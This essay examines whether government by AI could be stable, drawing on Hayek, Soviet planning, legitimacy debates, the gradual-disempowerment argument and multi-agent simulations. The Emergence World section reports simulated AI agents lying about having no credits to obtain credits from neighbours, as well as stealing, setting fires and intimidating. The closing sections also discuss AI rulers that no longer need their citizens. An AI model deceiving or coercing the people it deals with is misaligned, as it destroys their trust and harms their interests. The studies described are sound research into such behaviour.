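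Later work uses better methods but still relies mostly on games and simulations. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) tested an AI planner that gave out resources from a shared pool and relied on players to give some back. The planner increased players' gains by being generous when the pool was full and temporarily giving less to players who did not reciprocate. After studying its policy, the researchers wrote a simpler rule that they could explain, which worked about as well and was more popular. At least in this case, people got most of the benefit of the AI's discovery without an AI in charge.

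In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the tax simulation's specially trained networks with a language model. The model simulated both the planner and a hundred workers, whose biographies were based on American census data. The planner's taxes raised the simulation's measure of welfare by 93% compared with the actual 2024 federal tax rates. But the same model produced the policy, the workers' reactions and the judgements of whether they were satisfied, so the figure mainly shows how well the model's taxes suited workers it had simulated itself. When three simulated workers elected their own planner, two of them kept electing each other and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

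### Knowledge that a planner cannot collect

In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central office could plan an economy well, because it could never bring together the knowledge it needed. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which boat will sail half empty next week, and a foreman knows which machine overheats. Hayek thought that prices let people use this knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers start to use less of it. They don't need to know why the price rose, and nobody needs to know which of them can most easily switch to another metal. Sætra mentions this argument and replies briefly that wide participation would let an AI technocracy use dispersed knowledge too.

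The political scientist James C. Scott extended the objection from economies to states. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described how governments make a society "legible" by introducing fixed surnames, standard measures and land registers, so that distant officials can tax and manage it. In his best-known example, German foresters in the late eighteenth century replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which were easy to count and sell. The first generation of trees grew very well in the rich soil left by the old forest, but later generations often grew poorly without the plants, insects and fungi that the foresters had not counted. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, a study of contact tracing during the pandemic, observes that algorithms seem to suit a state seeking legibility, because they work at large scale and tend to centralise data and decisions.

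Soviet planning is the largest test of Hayek's argument, and its record is mixed. It turned a mostly peasant country into an industrial power within a few decades, but it was much worse at providing what people wanted to buy. Planners set targets, but only factory managers knew how much their factories could make. A manager who exceeded the target usually got a higher one the next year, so managers hid some of their capacity. They also met targets in ways that didn't help buyers. Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured them in tonnes. In 1959, the party leader of the Ryazan region promised to triple its meat deliveries within a year. He kept the promise by slaughtering dairy and breeding cattle and buying meat from other regions, and deliveries collapsed the year after.

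Better computers might have helped Soviet planners, but the Soviet Union never tested the idea at full scale. From the early 1960s, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov campaigned for a computer network to connect factories and planning offices across the country. Ministries fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund the full scheme.

Chile got further with Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government began in 1971 with the British consultant Stafford Beer. Nationalised factories sent figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where a program looked for unusual changes. Beer took local knowledge seriously, and his design called for the system to warn the factory first and alert higher officials only if the factory failed to solve the problem in time. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network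 to direct the trucks it still had. The strike showed that fast communication helps in an emergency, but the army overthrew Allende in September 1973, before the system was finished, so the project did not show whether a computer could help to plan an economy for long.

A defender of AI government can reply that all these planners relied on crude totals because no office could read a million letters. A language model can read every repair log, complaint and doctor's note without first reducing them to a table. It could compare Ryazan's meat deliveries with the movement of cattle from other regions and detect within days that something was wrong. The Polish economist Oskar Lange similarly suggested in the 1960s that a computer could solve the equations that markets solve slowly by trial and error. If Hayek's objection were only about the quantity of information, AI would have largely answered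 it.

But some knowledge does not exist until people are free to choose. A baker who wonders whether local customers would buy rye bread can only bake some and see, because the customers themselves may not know. Koster and colleagues found a small example of this when they trained a second AI on simulated players who always pursued their own interest. The resulting rule gave the head player very little. When real people played under it, the head players soon stopped investing, and 57% of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox behind such failures. To design a good rule, an AI needs to know how people would behave under it, but nobody can observe this before the rule exists.

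Researchers have partly solved this by repeated trial. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a method that starts with random rules, lets people play under them and vote, retrains the AI on the results, and repeats the process. After about seven rounds, it produced a rule more popular than strong ones designed by people. The method works because people keep making choices, so it supports Hayek's point as well as offering a way round it. But a game takes half an hour and a losing player loses very little, while a country that tried seven pension systems would need generations to see how each one turned out.

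People may also falsify information once a government uses it to rule. Soviet managers lied because the plan depended on their reports. If an AI gave money to the towns with the most convincing complaints, towns would use AI to write convincing complaints, and the ability to read a million letters would be much less useful. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know an AI is learning from their behaviour may change it to influence the resulting policy. Data from sensors and cameras are harder to falsify than reports, but people choose less freely when they know they are being watched, which destroys some of the knowledge the planner was trying to gather.

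Hayek's objection is strong against an AI that replaces people's choices with orders, but much weaker against one that sets traffic lights or tax rates and then watches how people respond, as long as people can respond honestly and someone can reverse a bad decision.

### Governments that depend on results

Even if an AI did govern better, the stability of its rule would depend on what happened in a bad year. In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset distinguished a government's effectiveness from its legitimacy, meaning people's belief in its institutions. Effectiveness can build this belief over time, but until then a government has little to rely on except its effectiveness. Lipset pointed to the Depression of the 1930s, which hurt many democracies. Those whose citizens firmly believed in them mostly survived, while the young republics in Germany and Austria did not.

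Singapore is the most encouraging case for justifying rule by results. The same party has governed since 1959, through several recessions, and its main claim to office has been that it governs competently. But it has also held regular elections and tightly restricted the opposition, so it is hard to tell how much of its hold on power comes from results.

Indonesia under Suharto shows the danger more clearly. The economy grew by around 7% a year for three decades, and this growth was his regime's main justification, along with order and a powerful army. In 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, the economy shrank by about 13%. Suharto resigned that May after riots and mass protests, and the political system he had built ended soon afterward. South Korea also needed a rescue from the International Monetary Fund, in December 1997. Two weeks later, its voters elected the opposition leader president,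 and the constitution survived. Koreans could blame the government without rejecting the political system, which was harder in Indonesia because the two were almost the same.

Economic success does not guarantee a regime's survival either. South Korea's dictatorship yielded to mass protests in 1987, while the economy was growing by more than 10% a year. Economic failure also does not always bring a regime down quickly. The Soviet Union lasted through many years of stagnation.

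An AI that ruled only because it produced the best results would be in a position more like Suharto's than a Korean president's. In the investment game, the best predictor of a player's vote was how much that player had received relative to their starting coins, and support of this kind can disappear as quickly as the payments do. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of health spending in Thailand, reports that an algorithm can outperform traditional methods, but concludes that the algorithm's legitimacy would also require accountability, participation and a way to contest decisions.

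Citizens might also be unable to tell whether a bad year was the AI's fault or would have been worse under anyone else. If they dismissed the AI, they would need a replacement. South Korea had an opposition ready to govern, but a country that had left policy to an AI for thirty years might have few people who still knew how to govern.

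## The view that rule by AI would lack authority or empty human institutions

A government whose support depends on its results is at risk when those results are poor, but some critics think an AI government would be in trouble even if it shortened hospital queues or balanced the budget. Several philosophers argue that it would still have no right to command anyone, because the people it governed could neither understand its decisions nor regard them as their own. Other critics, mostly lawyers and AI researchers, worry more that courts and ministries would keep their names while their staff lost the ability to run them, and that rulers would have less and less reason to care what citizens wanted.

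### Decisions that nobody can follow

The philosopher Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do. No machine has to seize power for this to happen. A tax office can become algocratic while human inspectors still sign every letter. Danaher sets aside the familiar worry that governments collect data in secret, and concentrates on the opacity of the decisions themselves. His argument is short:

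1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Legitimacy here means the right to rule. The first premise conflicts with the view that good results are enough for legitimacy. Danaher defends the premise by describing a court that treats witnesses cruelly because this makes its verdicts more accurate. Few people would call such a court legitimate. He also rejects the view that only the procedure matters, since a respectful procedure can still produce a terrible decision.

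Danaher supports the second premise with the example of Amazon's warehouses. The company's software puts each new item on whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products end up side by side. This wastes less space and time, but no worker can find anything without the software's directions. Nobody can follow how the system works, though everyone understands its purpose. Danaher thinks government could reach the same condition through small, sensible steps. Trade secrets make this hard to prevent. Machine learning does too, because it produces rules that even its programmers often cannot explain. New programs also run on top of old ones, and the output comes from all of them together. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, he thinks citizens need to know enough about the factors it uses to criticise those factors, not just what the program is for.

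Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, thinks the first premise is too strong. He says instead that a lack of understanding is a reason to think a decision less legitimate, which other reasons may outweigh. That seems right, since legitimacy plausibly comes in degrees. To compare the algorithm with the human alternative, he imagines a queen who judges criminal cases. Like real judges, she is harsher when she is hungry and has biases she does not notice. A sage who never explains herself begins to advise the queen, and independent auditors find that the verdicts become more accurate. Most people would welcome the sage. Now suppose the queen slowly acquires a knack for judging that she cannot put into words, and becomes more accurate still. Most people would welcome that too. Chomanski argues that they should then also accept a queen who reaches the same accuracy by deferring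 to the sage whenever the two disagree, since in both cases she cannot give the reasons for some of her verdicts.

Human reasons are also less transparent than they look. Chomanski cites research on bail hearings in which judges mentioned a complex set of considerations, but in practice followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

This is a good reply to anyone who holds machines to a standard that judges fail. But the story depends on the auditors, who can score the sage because a defendant either committed the crime or did not. Nobody could score a decision to close a rural hospital to shorten queues in the city, because people disagree about which result would be better, so citizens would have little to judge except the reasons.

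One of Chomanski's own examples also weakens his case. A town must consult its residents before it changes a law, so it holds a meeting that anyone may attend, in a place that only a helicopter can reach. He compares this to an algorithm that citizens could understand if they paid for the training. The people most affected by automated decisions are often the least able to pay. He suggests that voters may have little to lose, because most already know very little about how their governments decide things, since a single vote rarely changes anything. But a voter who never thinks about hospitals still benefits from the journalists, opposition politicians and patients' groups who do. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, holds that power is legitimate only if its users can explain it to the people on whose behalf they use it. Explaining it to a few hundred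 competent critics might be enough to meet that condition for a whole country, but an algorithm that even they could not understand would not meet it.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, makes a different objection. He argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, as when an official hides the reasons for a refusal and the applicant cannot appeal. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards that people apply to human rulers have less force against them. Volkov concludes that critics need new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate, but not that such rule is legitimate.

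Volkov's point has full force only against a system that no human controls. When people do control an automated system, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) ask in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* why those people are entitled to make its decisions. A minister who installs a program owes citizens an account of it, even if the program owes them nothing. Even when no human is in control, it would be odd to count the absence of duties in the ruler's favour, since a king who owed his subjects nothing would not have a better claim to their obedience for that reason.

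Danaher himself doubts that people should resist algocracy altogether. Understaffed tax agencies catch more evasion with algorithms, and a carefully built system might discriminate less than an official with unconscious prejudices. He sees a trade-off between these gains and the loss of understanding.

Even if his argument is sound, it does not follow that an AI government would fall. People can believe in a ruler whose decisions they cannot understand, and most subjects of most empires have had to. Opacity more directly threatens a government's ability to correct its own mistakes, because it makes decisions harder to appeal.

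### The consent of the losers

In a stable democracy, the side that loses an election mostly obeys the government anyway, which political scientists call losers' consent. The usual explanation is that the losers had a say, and that the winners are other people who will have to face them again at the next election. It is not obvious that people would be as willing to obey an AI government when it made decisions they disliked.

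Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, tests this with a thought experiment. An AI called Landru studies the wishes of the whole population and proposes laws. Its proposals are so much better than the politicians' own that the politicians start to adopt them unchanged. The politicians become expensive intermediaries, as some kings did under powerful ministers. When a politician then ignores Landru's advice, with bad consequences, the outraged citizens vote in a referendum to give Landru all lawmaking power.

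Slater stipulates that Landru's laws are the ones a fully informed public would want, but he thinks they still lack authorisation. An assistant who orders new office furniture without asking has wronged the employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same desks. If the employer had told the assistant to decide such things alone, the assistant would have done nothing wrong, but the employer still would not have made the decision. In the same way, a society that merely receives good laws is not governing itself. Slater would let AI help draft policies and have the community authorise them, perhaps by a vote, as long as the community gets an explanation it can understand.

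However, citizens authorise very few laws individually. British voters have only ever had three nationwide referendums, while Parliament passes dozens of acts in a typical year. Voters instead authorise a group of people to govern for a few years. An AI system could hold office on similar terms, with a licence that expired after five years unless voters renewed it, and a rival system or a human party on the ballot. Slater's objection would then be about as strong as it is against parliaments. It is much stronger against Landru's referendum, in which one generation gave away a choice that also belonged to later ones.

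In the Noema essay *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota argues that people ruled by AI would lose more than their vote. He draws on Francis Fukuyama's idea, taken from Hegel, that liberal democracy is the most stable form of government because it satisfies people's desire to be recognized as free and equal. An official can treat a citizen with respect or contempt, but an algorithm can do neither. Sorota therefore thinks better explanations would not help, since "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". He predicts that people who cannot confront anyone responsible will turn their anger on minorities and imaginary conspirators. If he is right, an AI government could be unstable even if it treated everyone fairly.

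A 2017 election in Virginia provides some evidence against a simple version of this view. The race for a seat in the House of Delegates ended in a tie, with control of the chamber at stake. As state law required, officials put the two names in a bowl and drew one. The Democrat, Shelly Simonds, lost the draw, conceded, ran again in 2019 and won. A random draw cannot recognise anyone as free and equal, but she could accept the result because the rule was older than the dispute, gave her an even chance and left her free to try again. People can apparently accept defeat by a mechanism when it operates inside a system they control, but this case doesn't show whether they would accept a mechanism that replaced that system.

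Many long-lived kingdoms and empires ranked their subjects by birth, so a regime can last without recognising its subjects as equals. Fukuyama's followers could answer that people who have once had equality will not give it up quietly. Researchers can ask people in surveys whether they would accept a machine's decision, but they can't easily find out how people would feel after twenty years of decisions that went against them. Sorota observes that representative government has already accustomed citizens to leaving decisions to specialists, which suggests that they might get used to AI as well. He prefers uses like Taiwan's vTaiwan platform, where software sorts thousands of public comments to find points of agreement, and people then settle the policy.

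### Institutions without practised people

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the courts, universities, the press and democracy. They argue that an institution survives because people learn its work from one another and adapt it as they go, and that AI interferes with this in three ways.

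The first problem is the loss of expertise. Suppose a benefits office lets software handle its ordinary claims. New staff no longer learn the work by doing it, so in fifteen years the office has no experienced staff to deal with unusual claims. When the software makes mistakes, the people who could be training others spend their time correcting them.

AI also removes occasions for judgement. An official who applies a rule by hand sometimes notices that it is unfair and argues for changing it. Software applies the same rule without anyone looking at it, and eventually few people inside or outside the office know what the rule is. Finally, AI isolates people. They deal with a machine instead of colleagues and lose practice in settling disagreements. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Half of the recipients came to see the colleague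 who sent it as less capable, and 42% as less trustworthy. Hartzog and Silbey expect these effects to make institutions lose their ability to adapt and the public's belief in them.

Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported American missiles. He correctly judged the report to be false and did not pass it on as an attack. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that a machine in his place would have disobeyed orders, because it would have had nothing at stake. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) extends this argument to ordinary government. It argues that officials with different views and incentives fight over decisions, and that a liberal state depends on their capacity to resist from within.

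Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI rarely produces original ideas has been harder to defend since 2026, when AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Obedience is also not a fixed property of software, because its makers can train it either to refuse unlawful orders or to follow them.

The law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, reports that Andrew Perlman, the dean of another law school, replied to it by asking what AI is supposed to be worse than. Perlman argues that Hartzog and Silbey describe institutions as they ought to work, whereas a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between flawed help from AI and no help. Horwitz thinks this partly misses the essay's point, which concerns the habits that hold institutions together, but he adds that those habits were in decline long before chatbots and that AI is speeding up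 the decline.

The loss of skill seems the strongest part of the argument, and also the easiest to prevent. Airlines face the same danger from autopilots, and they pay for pilots to rehearse emergencies in simulators. A court could have its junior lawyers decide a share of cases unaided. It would have to keep paying for this even when the software looked cheaper and better, and a finance ministry would then want to cut the funding. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* includes a simulation in which human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. The simulation's equations are assumed rather than drawn from the record of any institution, so these figures only illustrate how skill might be lost.

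### When rulers no longer need the ruled

A government might keep its staff well trained and still lose interest in its citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their people for two reasons. The visible reason is that people can make demands through elections and other means. The other is that states need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this need pushed rulers to make concessions such as schools and political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

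AI could weaken each of these ties. If machines did most of the work, AI profits would fund the state. Machines could also staff much of the police and army, and surveillance could detect a protest before it formed. This could happen without anyone planning it, because governments would automate to keep up with rival states, save money, and replace officials who might take bribes or build a following. Elections might continue, but rulers could ignore voters with less risk.

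Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. They also argue that generous welfare would not solve the problem, because if everyone lived on payments from a state that taxed AI companies, citizens would depend on the state far more than it depended on them.

The historical link between being needed and having rights is looser than this suggests, because being needed helps people only if they can withhold what others need from them. After the Black Death, labour was scarce across Europe. In England wages rose and serfdom gradually disappeared, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later bound peasants more tightly to the land. Swiss women had worked and paid taxes for generations before they won the vote in national elections in 1971.

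Rights have also survived where their holders had little such leverage. Pensioners in rich countries mostly do not work or fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions. People with severe disabilities have gained legal rights over the past half-century without becoming more useful as soldiers. Botswana's government has long drawn much of its revenue from diamonds, but the country has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, and the ruling party left office peacefully when it lost in 2024. Kuwait, which depends on oil revenue, fits the theory better. Its emir dissolved the elected parliament in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. Cross-country studies also disagree. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who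 followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that it does not.

These cases are a real difficulty for the claim that rights depend on leverage, but in each one, people without leverage could rely on others who had it. Pensioners have working children, and working judges and police enforce their rights. Botswana's government still needs nurses and soldiers to turn up. The record therefore gives fairly good grounds for thinking that rights could survive a partial loss of leverage. Full automation would take leverage away from nearly everybody at once, and history has no example of that, so the record provides very little evidence about whether rights would survive it.

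Which of these happens depends partly on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped with half of all jobs automated, a general strike would still be disruptive.

Machines might also provide the protection that disobedient soldiers provide. A police robot that acted only on a valid court order could be a better safeguard against a coup than a frightened conscript, but citizens would then depend on whoever could change the robot's instructions. Kulveit and colleagues add that aligning each system separately is not enough, because each could do its own task as intended while the economy and the state as a whole drifted away from what people want.

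### The price of obedience

All this would affect how long an AI government lasted as well as how just it was, because a government needs much less enforcement when people obey willingly. The sociologist Max Weber argued that self-interest and habit are not a reliable enough basis for rule, so every regime tries to make people believe in its legitimacy. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that most people will pay taxes if they think that the government keeps its side of the bargain and that their neighbours are paying too. She called such compliance "quasi-voluntary" because the government still punishes those who refuse.

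Suppose a country has ten million taxpayers and an inspector can pursue 200 of them a year. If 5% refuse to pay, the country needs 2,500 inspectors. If half refuse, it needs 25,000. Britain faced a milder form of this problem in 1990, when the government extended to England and Wales a local tax that charged most adults in an area the same amount, whether rich or poor. Millions did not pay, councils took huge numbers of them to court, and within a year the government announced that it would abolish the tax.

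To find out why people willingly obey the law, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after accounting for how likely they thought they were to be caught. People's views of the authorities depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether the outcome favoured them. Tyler relied on people's own reports of everyday offences such as illegal parking, so his findings may not apply to rebellion. An AI system that heard everyone out and treated like cases alike might still do well by his standard of fair treatment.

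But AI could also make willingness less important. If it could pursue each tax refuser for a hundredth of what an inspector costs, the country where half the taxpayers refused would spend only as much as 250 inspectors cost, a tenth of what the willing country spends on human ones. Denmark already relies less on taxpayers' honesty, to a modest degree, by having employers and banks report income automatically. Henrik Kleven and colleagues, who studied audits of about 40,000 Danish taxpayers, found in 2011 that people evaded almost no tax on income reported this way, but a good deal on income they declared themselves.

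Rulers who govern by force have always depended on the cooperation of the people who apply it, and keeping records could not remove that dependence. David Hume noted in the eighteenth century that a tyrant may drive his subjects like animals but must at least lead his own guards by their opinion of him. An AI government with mechanical guards might be the first without this dependence.

To last without willing compliance, such a government would have to meet several conditions at once. Machines would have to do nearly all the work that sustained it, including making and repairing other machines, or a strike could bring it down. Its surveillance would have to detect sabotage by a population that mostly wanted it gone, and its mechanical guards could not share a flaw that might disable them all at once. It would need accurate information from people with strong reasons to lie to it, and no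 foreign power could be strong enough to arm its opponents. No government is close to meeting these conditions in 2026, when power stations, chip factories and data centres still stop without people willing to come to work.

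## The view that small design choices would decide the outcome, and what simulated societies show

Simulations give reason to doubt that all AI governments would be equally stable. Researchers have let small groups of AI agents run towns, markets and fisheries, with results that range from orderly lawmaking to extinction within four days. Some people conclude that nobody can say whether AI rule would be stable without knowing exactly how its makers had set it up.

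The view that small design choices would decide the outcome could mean three things. The outcome could depend on which AI model makes the decisions, on the rules it works under, such as the voting rule, or on details that hardly anyone would call a decision, such as the phrasing of an instruction or a chance event on the first day. If the model or the rules decide the outcome, a government can test several and reject the bad ones. Tests are much less useful if the outcome depends on minor details, because the system the government puts into use will always differ in some small way from the one that passed.

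No experiment tests all three claims. The Emergence World study varied the model and kept the rules fixed, while a study of artificial markets varied the rules. Evidence on whether trivial details affect the outcome comes from running the same design many times and from changing a single sentence.

### Five towns with different models

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five copies of a simulated town and put ten AI agents in each. One town ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Gemini 3 Flash, one on Grok 4.1 Fast and one on GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Everything else was the same, including the agents' jobs, a constitution of five articles and a set of more than 120 tools. The towns ran for 15 days.

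Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Agents could earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant, but they could also ask for credits or steal them. At the town hall they could propose laws, which needed the support of 70% of the agents. A successful proposal could amend the constitution, create a new tool or permanently remove an agent.

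| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Highest turnout, about 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes | 0 |

*Emergence World*, a post on Emergence AI's website, reports the crime totals, which cover punches, thefts and arson. All the Grok agents died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they neglected the tasks that would have kept them alive and died within a week. All ten agents in the Gemini town survived despite 683 crimes there, so the crime rate alone did not determine whether agents survived.

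Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times. The numbers varied, but each town ended in much the same way every time. If chance had decided the outcome, the Grok town should sometimes have flourished. This is good evidence that, under these rules, the model mattered far more than luck. The evidence would be stronger if they had reported the number of runs and published more than one run for each town.

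The Claude town looks like a qualified success. Its agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Akkil and colleagues regard an approval rate above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. The voting rules may explain some of the unanimity. The proposer's support counted automatically, so a proposal passed as soon as six others had voted for it. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting often ended before every agent had taken part. But the agents still cast only about seven opposing votes in 15 days, despite instructions not to vote for everything, so they would probably pass bad laws just as easily.

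The Claude agents also lied. Akkil and colleagues had another AI model search every logged action for deception and checked its findings against the town's accounts. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town, more than in any other. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent one, when the ledger showed that it still had some. The figure exaggerates the number of separate lies, because a plea to five neighbours counted as five deceptions. The model's 29 original flags came from about six episodes, and 11 of those flags concerned experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react. More worryingly, the first flag came on the tenth day, so a one-week test would have found nothing.

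### Whether bad company corrupted the Claude agents

Emergence AI wrote that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese press report, likewise said that the agents had learned to steal and intimidate to survive.

The paper's own figures are much less dramatic. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole Flora's credits twice. Kade seems to have been retaliating against one aggressor rather than finding a new way to make a living.

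It is also too little evidence to show that Kade had changed. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town, and 3 in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. At the mixed town's rate, one would expect 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in four. Kade's circumstances also differed, since someone burned down Kade's home in the mixed town but not in the all-Claude town.

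The Grok agents provide better evidence that neighbours matter, and they changed in the opposite direction. They broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. Gemini agents changed much less, from 5.3% to 4.2%, and two of them committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. If these differences are real, a government could not predict how a mix of models would behave by averaging their separate records.

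The exact counts deserve little weight. The paper reports 237 violations in the mixed town, while the company reports 352 crimes, and the paper puts Flora's fires at 28 in one place and 56 in another. The mixed town failed to replace its dead agents. Its agents approved a proposal to create a new member called Lux, and two survivors wrote a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared.

### How far to trust the five towns

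The study has other limits. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models and ran Grok without its reasoning mode, so some of the differences may reflect ability more than character. Starvation in the GPT-5-mini town, for instance, looks more like incompetence than a political tendency.

The instructions probably also caused some of the disorder. Each agent had to maintain its "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others as ways to do this, but also described physical violence as a crime. The conflict mediator's role was to "manufacture productive conflict". The experiment therefore shows how four models handled mixed messages about violence. Because every town had the same instructions, it doesn't show whether the Grok agents would have lived longer under better ones.

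The researchers also work for Emergence AI, which has an interest in the result. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes the company as an enterprise AI startup, and its own post concludes that future systems will need "formally verified safety architectures". A firm that sells agent systems benefits if customers believe that choosing a safe model is not enough. However, the researchers released their prompts and logs, and they disclosed the deceptions that counted against their best-behaved town.

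### One market under five sets of rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the agents the same and changed the rules. Four AI buyers and four AI sellers could each trade one item per period. The item was worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers, and it cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. A buyer gained the item's value minus the price, and a seller gained the price minus the cost. The maximum total gain is (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120, reached when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. Chupilkin measured efficiency as the share of this maximum that the agents achieved.

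The agents traded under five rules:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers name fixed prices and buyers choose among them.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers name the prices and sellers choose.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and either accept an existing offer or make their own.
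- In bilateral bargaining, a program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades only if the buyer's one bid is at least as high as the seller's one ask.

Chupilkin ran ten markets of five periods for each combination of rule and model. The table gives efficiency in per cent.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
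| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bid | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The rules also determined who gained. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that set the prices did worse, apparently because it made generous offers to be sure of a trade. If a government let AI agents trade water rights for farmers, its choice of which side posted prices could move most of the gain from one group of farmers to another, and few people would notice that the choice was political.

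In this market, the rules mattered about as much as the model. The averages for the best and worst rules are 32 points apart. Averaged over the five rules, GPT-5 reached 81% and Claude Sonnet 57%, a gap of 24 points. But neither average predicts how a particular model will do under a particular rule. Gemini was the best model at bargaining and by far the worst in the double auction, so which model trades best depends on the rules. The simulated towns all had the same voting threshold and the same way of earning credits, and a different town might have come out best under other rules.

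Chupilkin's results are stronger evidence that rules matter than that small differences do. The five markets are quite different institutions, and economists would expect them to perform differently with human traders too. A good rule can also make the choice of model less important. In the call market, a program does the matching, and three of the four models achieved over 90%. However, the market was very small, with no real money, one set of values and costs, and only five periods in which to learn.

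### A shared lake, with and without laws

To see how much chance matters, researchers have to run the same design repeatedly and count how often it fails. Piatti, Jin and colleagues did this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses. The aim is to keep it going for 12 months.

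Slight overfishing is enough to destroy the fish stock. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the remaining 40 tons grow to only 80. The next month's catch leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month, the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 are left.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models of the time on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. They ran each model five times on each problem. Most models failed every time, often in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, lasted the full year in eight of its 15 runs. The problems differed in difficulty, but that cannot explain all the variation. Eight is not a multiple of five, so GPT-4o must have had both successes and failures on at least one problem.

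Luck therefore mattered in GovSim, although the simulated towns ended the same way each time. This is probably because luck matters most for a society close to the line between success and failure. GPT-4o was near that line, while the weakest models overfished so badly that no luck could save them. The Grok agents in the town were probably just as far from safety. A government could easily mistake a system near the line for a reliable one, because a design that failed one time in ten would still pass ten trials in a row about 35% of the time.

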